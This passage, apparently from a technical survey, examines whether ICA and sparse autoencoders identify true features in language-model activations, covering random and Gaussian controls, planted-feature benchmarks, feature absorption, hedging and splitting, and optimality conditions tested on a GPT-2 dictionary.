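Liu and Han found only moderate agreement between ICA components and SAE atoms. If the two methods were finding the same features, each ICA component should point in nearly the same direction as some SAE atom. The table gives the absolute cosine with the nearest atom for the worst, median and best matches among the sampled components.

| Model | Worst match | Median match | Best match |
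|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some agreement would occur by chance, because a large dictionary has an atom fairly close to any direction. With 30,000 random atoms in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the nearest atom to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. The median match is far better than this, but the worst is not.

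An ICA component and an SAE atom can behave similarly even when their cosine is moderate. The "after" component has a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE atom, but that atom was the SAE's most active on the component's strongest example. In other cases the two methods seem to divide the activations differently. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span. The two methods therefore detect some of the same structure but do not select the same set of axes.

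### Other causes of non-Gaussian directions

Clusters can also produce non-Gaussian projections. If the data form two tight clusters of equal size, the projection onto the line between them has an excess kurtosis close to −2. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) traces the use of low kurtosis for separating such mixtures to Peña and Prieto (2001). A small cluster raises the kurtosis instead. If 1% of tokens sit in a tight group away from the rest, the projection towards that group has an excess kurtosis of about 95, the same as for a feature active on 1% of tokens.

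Gemma has a component for Turkish text, with an excess kurtosis of 28. The component could be a feature that adds a fixed direction to whatever else the activation contains, or Turkish tokens could occupy a separate region with a different internal structure. Either could produce the same distribution along this one direction, so to tell which is right, researchers would have to check whether the rest of the activation varies in the same way for Turkish and other text.

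Outliers are a more basic problem. If one token in a million lies 100 standard deviations from the mean, it adds about 100 to the kurtosis. Normalising and using the log cosh function both reduce this risk, but a few unusual tokens can still give a direction high kurtosis. Training can also produce non-Gaussian axes as by-products, such as the extreme coordinates in models trained with Adam.

### Finding structure in noise

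A search over many directions can find non-Gaussian projections even in pure Gaussian noise. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) shows that which shapes are possible depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples as both grow. If the samples vastly outnumber the dimensions, every projection looks Gaussian. If the two grow in proportion, some non-Gaussian shapes are possible and others are not. If the dimensions vastly outnumber the samples, every distribution has some projection of the noise that approximates it.

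Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, found the exact limit for the proportional case. They measured the distance from a standard Gaussian by how far the projected values would have to move, in root-mean-square terms, to match it. For n samples in d dimensions, the largest possible distance is √(d/n) standard deviations. With 768 dimensions, this is 0.88 for 1,000 samples and 0.028 for a million.

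Liu and Han's million activations are therefore a reasonable number for GPT-2. They also tried fitting with only 1,000 normalised activations, and 9 of the 12 layers converged under the strict rule. With so few samples, a search could find very non-Gaussian directions in noise, so convergence alone is not evidence of real structure.

*Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) describes a component that is flat except for a spike as a typical result of having too few samples. The search can produce one by pointing w at a single observation. In 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with variance one, each vector has a length of about 27.7. Pointing w at one of a million such vectors gives that vector a projection of 27.7, which adds 27.7⁴/1,000,000, or 0.59, to the kurtosis. All but one of the 50 sampled GPT-2 components exceed that figure. The figure grows with the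 square of the number of dimensions, and would be 5.3 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so larger models need many more samples before a given kurtosis is equally strong evidence of a non-Gaussian direction.

An algorithm may not find the most misleading direction, even though it exists. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) worked out exactly which projected distributions a broad class of methods, including many based on gradients, can find in Gaussian noise when the numbers of samples and dimensions grow in proportion. They suggest treating a projection as a sign of real structure only if its distribution falls outside that set.

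Activations from the same document are also not independent samples. Liu and Han drew their million tokens from 10,000 documents, about 100 per document. A direction that responded to only one document would have very high kurtosis without representing anything general. The annotators' new prompts help guard against this, because a direction fitted to one document or one token would be unlikely to respond to them as predicted.

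### More features than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it cannot find all the features in superposition, even with unlimited data. Some versions of ICA allow larger dictionaries, but several have objectives whose best solutions contain duplicate atoms.

Kurtosis can also fail to show where the features are. The three independent Laplace sources in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, have identifiable directions, but the excess kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction. As a projection turns away from one source it turns towards another, and the effects cancel exactly. Measuring kurtosis would show that the whole plane is non-Gaussian but would not single out any direction in it. Statistics that depend on higher moments, such as the average of log cosh, can distinguish the source directions, but FastICA would still return only two perpendicular axes for the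 three sources.

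## Experiments with known answers and random controls: can the sparse model itself be tested?

The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes apply only if sparse combinations of atoms generated the data. To use them on a language model, researchers need evidence that its activations were generated this way. Finding a sparse dictionary with an SAE doesn't by itself establish this, because an SAE finds one for almost anything. With k = 40, a TopK SAE describes every activation using at most 40 atoms, and it would describe random noise in the same way. If the activations don't have a sparse generator, the theorems give no reason to think that the dictionary is unique. It is therefore circular to trust the dictionary because of the sparse model while using the dictionary as evidence for that model.

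A large dictionary can fit activations well even when there is no structure to find, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the activations have sparse structure. For example, suppose the data are Gaussian noise in 100 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction, and the dictionary has 3,200 random atoms, split into 20 groups of 160. For each data point, we pick the atom in the first group that points most nearly towards it, subtract that atom's contribution, and repeat with the next group on what is left. The best of 160 random atoms removes about 7% of the remaining squared length, so after 20 choices about 23% (0.93²⁰) is left. This 20-sparse code therefore explains about 77% of the variance of pure noise, whereas 20 principal components would explain 20%, and any other random dictionary of the same size would do equally well.

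The fact that people can understand the features doesn't settle the matter either. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) says it is unclear how much evidence interpretable dictionaries provide for superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from transformers with random weights were similarly interpretable to those from trained ones.

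To judge an SAE's output as evidence, we need to know how often the method finds sparse features that exist and how often it appears to succeed without finding any. We can measure the first with artificial data, and random controls help us estimate the second.

### Right atoms, wrong codes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) approached the first question mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assumed that independent sparse features generate the activations, and studied a simplified SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They found that even the best possible SAE of this kind generally fails to recover the features fully.

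In one of their examples, three atoms lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The optimal SAE has exactly the right atoms, but its code is (0.3, 0, 0). The three atoms add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength gives a second exact code, (0.4, 0.2, 0). The SAE finds neither exact code because it estimates each strength in a single step, from the activation's inner product with the atom, and the other active atoms reduce that inner product. A better encoder could find an exact code, but no method could determine from the activation alone which of the two was the true one.

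Both problems disappear if the features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is then optimal, and that it is the only optimum if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features. Their proof requires that no two atoms have a positive inner product. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can satisfy this, so for 768-dimensional activations the theorem covers at most 1,536 features, far fewer than SAEs are usually trained to find.

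For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight in the training loss to coordinates where more features overlap. This improved the features in their experiments, but it assumes the measured coordinates are meaningful, which is hard to justify in the residual stream.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the more general point that an SAE's codes may be wrong even if it has the correct dictionary and rebuilds every activation exactly. The paper gives an upper bound on the error in the codes that depends on the dictionary's coherence and the codes' sparsity, and a lower bound that comes from instability between encoder and decoder. Adding a training term that rewards self-consistent codes improved recovery on artificial data. A feature is a direction together with the inputs on which it is active, so recovering features requires correct codes as well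 as the correct dictionary.

### Zero error without the true features

The atoms can also be wrong even when the fit is perfect. Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. An SAE with the atoms (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 can rebuild the first feature from its first two atoms, and the second from its first and third. The reconstruction error is zero, but none of the atoms matches either feature.

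Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this problem is general. When features are extremely sparse, the reconstruction error depends almost entirely on how well the SAE rebuilds each feature on its own. If the SAE also has more atoms than there are features, many solutions have zero error, and some of them contain no true feature.

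Their result concerns only reconstruction error, so it is weaker evidence against sparse coding than it may appear. In the two-feature example, the false dictionary needs two active atoms where the true one needs one. TopK with k = 1 would rule out the false dictionary, because a single atom can reconstruct a feature exactly only if it points in that feature's direction. With k = 2, both dictionaries would have zero error. The sparsity setting therefore has to be close to the true sparsity, which researchers don't know when they work with a real network.

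Training can also stop at a poor solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one atom responds to both features and a second never responds. The SAE rebuilds each feature as the average of the two, (½, ½), so its error is well above zero. Adjusting the decoder alone does not reduce the error, nor does a small adjustment to the encoder alone. They prove that such *partial minima* exist for a wide range of ways of merging features, and use them to explain feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. One remedy is to restart atoms that have stopped responding, which gave them a lower final loss for an SAE on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

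### Tests with planted features

Tang and colleagues tested several types of SAE on artificial activations with known features, a test they call the Linear Representation Bench. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with many more features per dimension. In one version all features were equally common, and in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16.

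Besides TopK, both groups tested JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active atoms than others. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of several sizes.

| | Tang and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies |
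|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 100 |
| Average number active | About 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Atoms in the SAE | 16,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Recovered by TopK | 85% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK | 85% | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| Recovered by Matryoshka | 84% | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Recovered by JumpReLU | 0% | Almost none | 7–9% |

The percentages are not exactly comparable, because Tang and colleagues compared the planted features with the SAE's encoder directions, while Korznikov and colleagues used its decoder directions.

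JumpReLU failed on the Linear Representation Bench because it used an average of 1,572 atoms for each activation, when about 10 would have been enough. An ordinary ReLU SAE used 2,787 and also recovered nothing. Neither result tests whether sparsity can identify features, because the codes were too dense.

The results for equal frequencies are harder to dismiss because all four SAEs had the right number of atoms and average sparsity, and TopK's near-perfect score shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. The other three therefore failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active atoms for each input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

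Those three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance. This is less than the 77% that a step-by-step search can explain in pure noise, using random atoms with the same dimensions, dictionary size and sparsity.

With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK therefore missed more than half of the features, but those features account for very little of the activity. Whether that matters depends on the purpose, since someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would care most about the features it missed.

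Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be even harder, because real features are correlated. In a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With k = 100, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest atom was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the others.

In another respect, though, recovering features from their artificial data is probably harder than from a language model's activations. The compressed sensing condition, n ≥ Ck log(m/k), holds in their set-up only if C is below about 1, whereas the experiment by Bruckstein and colleagues corresponded to a C of about 1.9. For the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model, with 160 of 73,728 atoms active in 2,304 dimensions, the condition holds for any C up to about 2.3. The poor recovery in 100 dimensions may therefore not carry over to real models.

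### Partly random SAEs on a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked instead whether common tests can tell a trained SAE from a partly random one. They mainly used activations from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, and they built three kinds of control:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the atoms are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
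- In the *frozen encoder*, random directions determine when each atom is active, and only the thresholds and the atoms themselves can learn.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, and a second uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. In the strictest version of sparse probing, a classifier must detect a concept using only the single feature most associated with it. In causal editing, researchers replace parts of the code for "Paris" with the corresponding parts for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

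The controls scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures do not all come from the same control, as the full results for BatchTopK show:

| | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
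| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Among the controls, the frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAEs on probing but did badly on causal editing, where the soft-frozen decoder did best. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. So the tests detect a difference in most cases, but it is often small.

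The controls are also less random than they sound. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training pushes it towards. The nearest of 73,728 random atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with that direction. When the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, the encoder can still learn when each atom should be active, and the interpretability test measures only that. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for that test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

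An early abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict against SAEs, which is better supported. If an SAE with nearly random atoms does as well at causal editing as a trained one, a good score is weak evidence that the trained SAE's atoms are right. The matching scores are not evidence that those atoms are wrong, and they have no bearing on whether the model has sparse features for an SAE to find.

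One of their observations does count against the atoms. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms had barely turned from their random starting directions. If the rest of training does not turn them much further, the dictionary partly depends on those starting directions. This would help explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of one SAE's features reappeared with a different random seed.

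Other tests separate features from controls much more clearly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment with TopK SAEs on two small Pythia models. The experimenters chose features that were unusually active before a particular next token, removed each feature from the residual stream, and measured whether this harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the features, but for only 0.5% of controls matched for activity. The proportion of features ranged from 24% in an early layer of the smaller model to 58% in a later layer of the larger one.

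This is good evidence that many of these features have specific effects on the model's output, which is relevant to whether the network uses them. It is weaker evidence that they are the right axes, because a direction that overlaps substantially with the true one would also affect the token. A soft-frozen SAE might therefore pass the same test.

### The geometry that each SAE assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that different types of SAE rely on different assumptions about what a concept looks like, and that each type finds only concepts that fit its assumptions.

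The analysis starts with the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and then moves the result to the nearest permitted code. For a ReLU SAE, the permitted codes are those without negative entries. A TopK SAE also requires that at most k entries are non-zero. The set of permitted codes determines the region of activation space in which an atom can be active.

A ReLU or JumpReLU atom responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three groups of activations lie in a row at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), no atom can respond to the middle group without also responding to one of the others. TopK keeps only the atoms with the largest activations, and each atom responds within a wedge, which separates concepts by angle. TopK also allows the same number of active atoms for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Concepts probably vary in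 this respect. Truth may need only one direction, while models can represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane.

In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the same researchers report that experiments on artificial clusters matched these predictions. When no flat boundary separated a cluster from the rest of the data, ReLU and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders had no atom that responded selectively to it. TopK sparse autoencoders poorly reconstructed clusters with more than k dimensions. The researchers saw similar limitations with a small language model trained on formal languages and with an image model.

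They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance to each of a set of learned points and gives most of the weight to the nearest ones. It did well on both kinds of cluster. But a method based on distances to points suits clustered data, so this result does not establish that language models represent concepts as clusters.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between concepts as directions and concepts as points. The choice changes what it means to recover a concept, because combining directions with non-negative weights produces a cone that extends without limit, while averaging points produces a bounded shape with the points at its corners.

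This worsens the circularity, because even if every ReLU SAE trained on a model found the same dictionary and every SpaDE found the same set of points, the two results could disagree. The uniqueness theorems could not resolve that disagreement, since they only rule out alternatives of the same form.

### Predictions that could fail

One way out of the circle is to test predictions of the sparse model that could turn out to be false.

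*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations of networks against explicit alternatives, such as networks with random weights, partly trained networks and random rotations of a representation. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found apparent responses because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

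Researchers could test the sparse model against a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations, since a Gaussian has no preferred axes once whitened. They could draw as many artificial activations from it as they have real ones, train the same type of SAE on each set, and compare the reconstruction errors on held-out activations. If the real activations had a sparse generator and training found it, they should be easier to reconstruct than the artificial ones.

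The random atoms in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues are a step towards this comparison. Uniformly random atoms explained 43% of the variance of Gemma's activations, close to the roughly 47% that a step-by-step search with a dictionary of the same size would explain in Gaussian noise with no preferred directions. Atoms drawn to match the covariance of the activations explained 57%, and trained atoms explained 85%. Some of the improvement from 57% to 85% might also appear if the data were Gaussian, because training can adapt the atoms to the directions of greatest variance in ways that random drawing does not. Measuring how much would require training an SAE on the Gaussian data.

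Unlike kurtosis, this test is barely affected by variation in the vectors' length, so that variation alone would not make the activations look sparse. When a vector's length changes, its TopK code can scale with it, which would leave the proportion of variance explained the same apart from small effects of the SAE's offsets.

Structures other than sparse sources would also make activations easier to reconstruct than the Gaussian control. Tight clusters are easy to rebuild from a few atoms, and so is a single source that moves the activation along a curve, even though the atoms along the curve are arbitrary. Better reconstruction than the control would therefore show that the activations aren't Gaussian, but it wouldn't establish a unique dictionary. Failing to beat the control wouldn't refute the sparse model either. Elhage and colleagues point out that a superposition of sparse variables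 looks more Gaussian as the number of variables grows, and the planted-feature tests suggest that an SAE can miss sparse features known to be present.

An experiment can use controls with the same covariance as the features and still not test the sparse model. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared 512 SAE features from a small Pythia model with Gaussian copies that had the same covariance but no connection to the labels in a set of film reviews. The method selected 129 features as relevant to whether a review was positive, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. This tests whether a feature carries information about sentiment, which it could do without being an axis of a sparse generator. The other 383 features may well represent something else.

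An SAE's error provides a more demanding test of the sparse model. If the model is correct, the error should consist of noise and features that the SAE has not yet learned, so a larger dictionary should remove most of the part that isn't noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that about half of the error vector can be predicted linearly from the activation. The other half seems to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. This is some evidence that sparse linear features describe only part of the activations, whatever the dictionary's size.

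Independence can also be tested, but the result is harder to interpret for SAE codes than for ICA components. If features were independent and an average of 40 were active, the number active would typically vary by about 6 from one token to the next. TopK allows at most k on every token, so its codes can be dependent even if the true features are independent. Dependence among the true features would not refute the sparse model, because it would rule out only the argument for a unique set of axes that relies on independence, not the one that relies on sparsity.

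The last check is whether methods with different assumptions find the same directions. If ICA and an SAE did, neither the independence assumption nor the sparsity assumption could explain the match alone. Liu and Han found only moderate agreement, and it varied widely between components. Even a close match could come from a small cluster of unusual tokens, since both methods tend to find heavy-tailed directions.

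Because the results are this uneven, testing individual directions makes more sense than accepting or rejecting a whole dictionary. If a direction appears under both methods, responds as predicted to new text and has a specific effect when removed, it has passed tests that a sparse method does not guarantee it will pass. However, the uniqueness theorems apply to an entire dictionary, so showing that some atoms pass these tests does not extend the theorems' guarantee to the rest.

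## Correlated and nested concepts: what happens when sources are not independent

Every Labrador is a dog, so a feature for Labradors should be active only when a feature for dogs is active too. Other concepts, such as chess and bishops, merely tend to appear together, and others, such as March and June, exclude each other. These kinds of dependence cause different problems for ICA and for sparse coding.

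Suppose a network adds a unit vector d to its activations for every dog, and also adds a perpendicular unit vector r if the dog is a labrador. Dogs appear on 2% of tokens and labradors on 0.5%, so the activation is d on 1.5% of tokens, d + r on 0.5%, and zero on the rest.

### Correlation, exclusion and nesting

ICA's components are uncorrelated by construction, so two correlated features can't both be among them. If the correlation is moderate, though, the components can still closely match the features. For two features with a correlation of 0.5, there is a pair of uncorrelated components that each have a correlation of 0.97 with their corresponding feature, although the identifiability theorems no longer guarantee that ICA will find that pair. Mutually exclusive features are even less of a problem when they are rare, because two features that are each active on 1% of tokens and never coincide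 have a correlation of only −0.01.

Dogs and labradors also have a correlation of 0.5, but here ICA gives one component for labradors and one for other dogs, with none for dogs in general. This is because the projections with the highest kurtosis in the plane of d and r are one that responds only to labradors (excess kurtosis 195) and one that responds only to other dogs (62). A projection that responds equally to all dogs has an excess kurtosis of 45, which is close to the lowest in the plane.

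Sparse coding works better with correlated sources because its uniqueness proofs require varied active sets, not independence. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained very small SAEs on two perpendicular features and varied how often they occurred together. With two atoms, the SAE learned both features correctly whether their correlation was positive or negative. With only one atom, it learned one feature mixed with part of the other. They call this *hedging* and attribute it to the squared error, which is lower when one atom reconstructs both features roughly than when it reconstructs one exactly. In the dog example, the single direction with the lowest error is d + 0.30r.

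| Relation | ICA | Sparse dictionary with enough atoms | Sparse dictionary with too few atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive correlation | Cannot return both features exactly | Can learn both features | Adds some of the missing feature, unless the ℓ1 penalty is strong |
| Mutual exclusion | Little effect if the features are rare | Can learn both features | Subtracts some of the missing feature |
| Nesting | Returns exclusive classes | Returns exclusive classes | Adds some of the missing feature, whatever the penalty |

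Nesting also makes agreement between ICA and an SAE less informative. Both methods would divide the dogs the same way, so their agreement would not show that the network lacks a feature for dogs in general.

### How absorption lowers the cost

Suppose a dictionary's atoms are d and r. The code for a labrador uses both atoms at strength 1, so its ℓ1 norm is 2. The code for any other dog uses only d, at strength 1, so its norm is 1. The average ℓ1 norm per token is 0.005 × 2 + 0.015 × 1 = 0.025.

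Replacing r with an atom that points along d + r lets the dictionary represent a labrador with that atom alone. Because d + r has length √2 and atoms have length one, the atom's strength must be √2, so the penalty for a labrador is 1.41. The average penalty falls by 12%, to 0.0221, and the dictionary still rebuilds every activation exactly. If the penalty counted active atoms instead of adding their strengths, it would fall from 2 to 1 for a labrador.

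The atom d still has the right direction for dogs, but it no longer activates on labradors, which is an example of feature absorption. The second atom activates on exactly the labradors, but its direction is partly the direction for dogs in general.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and gave a similar proof, except that they let the atoms grow longer, so the sparsity penalty for the joint case fell to 1. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an atom for words starting with S was inactive on "short", while an atom for the word "short" was active. The "short" atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the S atom normally is. Removing it greatly reduced the model's score for S, relative to other letters, as the first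 letter of "short". Removing only the part of the atom outside the S direction had no significant effect. So the network still represented the first letter on that token, although the S atom was inactive.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that measured absorption rates depend on thresholds set by hand, and that the language-model tests cover only first letters. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often absorption affects other concepts.

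Imperfect nesting can also weaken the activation of the parent's atom. In one of the 2024 toy experiments, the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's atom was active at only 0.67 when both features were present at strength 1.

### A condition on every optimal dictionary

The cost calculation compares two particular dictionaries, whereas Dorrell's conditions apply to every optimal one. The objective is the average of

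‖x − Dz − b‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁,

where b is an offset, the codes are non-negative and the atoms have length one. The codes can take any non-negative values, whereas an SAE has to compute them with an encoder, so the results describe an ideal that SAEs approximate.

A dictionary and its codes are locally optimal only if no small change lowers the objective. To state what this implies, choose an atom i. For every atom j, let cⱼ be its cosine with atom i, and let uⱼ be its strength on a given input divided by its average strength over all inputs. Then

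(1 − c₁, 1 − c₂, …) ∈ conv{(u₁, u₂, …) : zᵢ = 0}.

Here conv means the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points in the braces. How the other atoms behave while atom i is off restricts the angles they can make with it. For a single pair of atoms, 1 − c must lie between the other atom's smallest and largest values of u while atom i is off.

Suppose atom i is active on all dogs and the other atom only on labradors. Whenever the dog atom is off, the labrador atom is off too, so u is always 0. The convex hull is then the single point 0, and the condition requires c = 1, which means the two atoms point in the same direction. No optimal dictionary can therefore contain them as separate atoms.

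A small amount of absorption lowers the objective. If we reduce the dog atom's strength on labradors by ε, we can keep the reconstruction the same by tilting the labrador atom towards the dog atom and raising the labrador atom's strength by about εc, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two atoms. The total strength then falls by about ε(1 − c), which is positive unless the atoms are identical. The argument holds even if the directions are not perpendicular.

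Exclusive classes satisfy the condition much more easily. If class j has probability qⱼ, each class k can keep its own atom as long as the sum of qⱼ(1 − cⱼ) over the other classes is at most 1, where cⱼ is now the cosine between atoms j and k. With perpendicular atoms, the sum is the total probability of the other classes, so the condition holds as long as some inputs have no active class. If every input belongs to one of the classes, perpendicular atoms are unstable.

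There are two ways to turn nested concepts into exclusive classes. In *feature splitting*, each kind of dog gets its own atom and there is no general dog atom. Absorption also keeps an atom for the remaining dogs, so Dorrell describes it as splitting with an extra class for "none of the others". *Tree SAE* gives a similar example of splitting, in which an SAE has separate atoms for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

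The problem remains if the dictionary has an atom for dogs but none for labradors. A related condition shows that the dictionary cannot leave a perpendicular labrador direction entirely in its error, so the dog atom must include some of it, as it did in the hedging experiments.

A strong penalty can have the opposite effect and merge the children into their parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this happens if several children can be active at once, such as apple, banana and pear under fruit. Each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction and the rᵢ are perpendicular to it and to each other. If k children are active and the penalty is λ per active atom, using an atom for each child costs λk. Using only the parent atom costs λ for the atom and α²k in squared error. The parent alone is cheaper if

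λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and falls towards 0.25 as more become active. In 12 of 16 artificial settings, trained TopK SAEs switched from one solution to the other near the predicted threshold. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the specific features disappear and the general one survives.

### Very large dictionaries and dense variables

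Given enough atoms, sparse coding splits independent features too. Suppose a code represents an activation with two atoms, d₁ and d₂, at strengths a₁ and a₂. A single atom in the direction of the activation would need strength ‖a₁d₁ + a₂d₂‖, which is less than a₁ + a₂ unless d₁ and d₂ are parallel. With no limit on the number of atoms, an optimal code therefore never needs more than one at a time.

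In this limit, every atom points from the offset b towards some of the activations, and two activations share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from b. As λ approaches zero, the best offset approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Activations within λ of the offset need no atom.

Ten independent features that are either on or off can form 1,023 non-empty combinations. If all ten are off together on more than half of the inputs, the geometric median is at zero and each combination gets its own atom. For example, the dictionary would have an atom for "red triangle" instead of separate atoms for "red" and "triangle". If the features also vary in strength, almost every activation lies on its own ray. According to Dorrell's conference abstract, larger SAEs can eventually stop splitting features, but according to the revised paper,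 splitting continues "ad infinitum". The limit is the same in both versions. Splitting stops when every ray has an atom, which for real activations might require nearly as many atoms as tokens.

Splitting is therefore not evidence that a network contains finer concepts. The 2026 survey describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a better combination of error and sparsity than the best dictionary of two atoms.

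A source that is active much of the time can also get several atoms. SAEs for Gemma 2 have atoms that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and these often form *antipodal pairs*, which point in opposite directions. Dorrell explains the pairs by solving the one-dimensional case, where there are at most two rays from the median. If a variable takes its lowest value more than half the time, that value is the median, all other values lie on one side of it, and one atom is enough. Otherwise, an optimal dictionary uses two opposite atoms, one for values above the median and one for values below it. This would explain why none of the paired atoms is active on more than half of the tokens. The pairs also disappear if the SAE allows negative codes, so they seem to come from the restriction to positive codes.

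### Tests on a GPT-2 dictionary

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a public SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 8. About 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5% of the 65,024 test tokens, which gives about 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on new text from the SAE's training distribution, even when rarer atoms were included, which raised the number of pairs to 77 million. Tests of up to 100 atoms at once also found no violations, but they covered only 25 target atoms.

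This is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. If an atom is active on 0.5% of tokens, its value of u is typically about 200 when it is active, while 1 − c is at most 2. A pair therefore usually passes if the child is active without its parent on a single token. An atom that accompanies another on 324 of its 325 occurrences could still satisfy the condition. The result shows that the dictionary contains no strict nests among its common atoms, but it may contain many near-nests.

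Dorrell then applied the same SAE to activations it had not been trained on. It produced 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. At layer 10, the SAE's squared error was larger than the variance of the activations, so a dictionary can have few violations and still fit poorly. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 violations had a common cause, a parent atom that had become active on every token near the start of a passage.

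Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One atom responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text, it is active so often that atoms for ordinary grammar are never active without it. On English text, one of those grammar atoms was active 2,129 times, 2,115 of them without the foreign-word atom. The violations therefore show that the dictionary no longer suits the text, not that the network uses a hierarchy of concepts.

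### Remedies and what they assume

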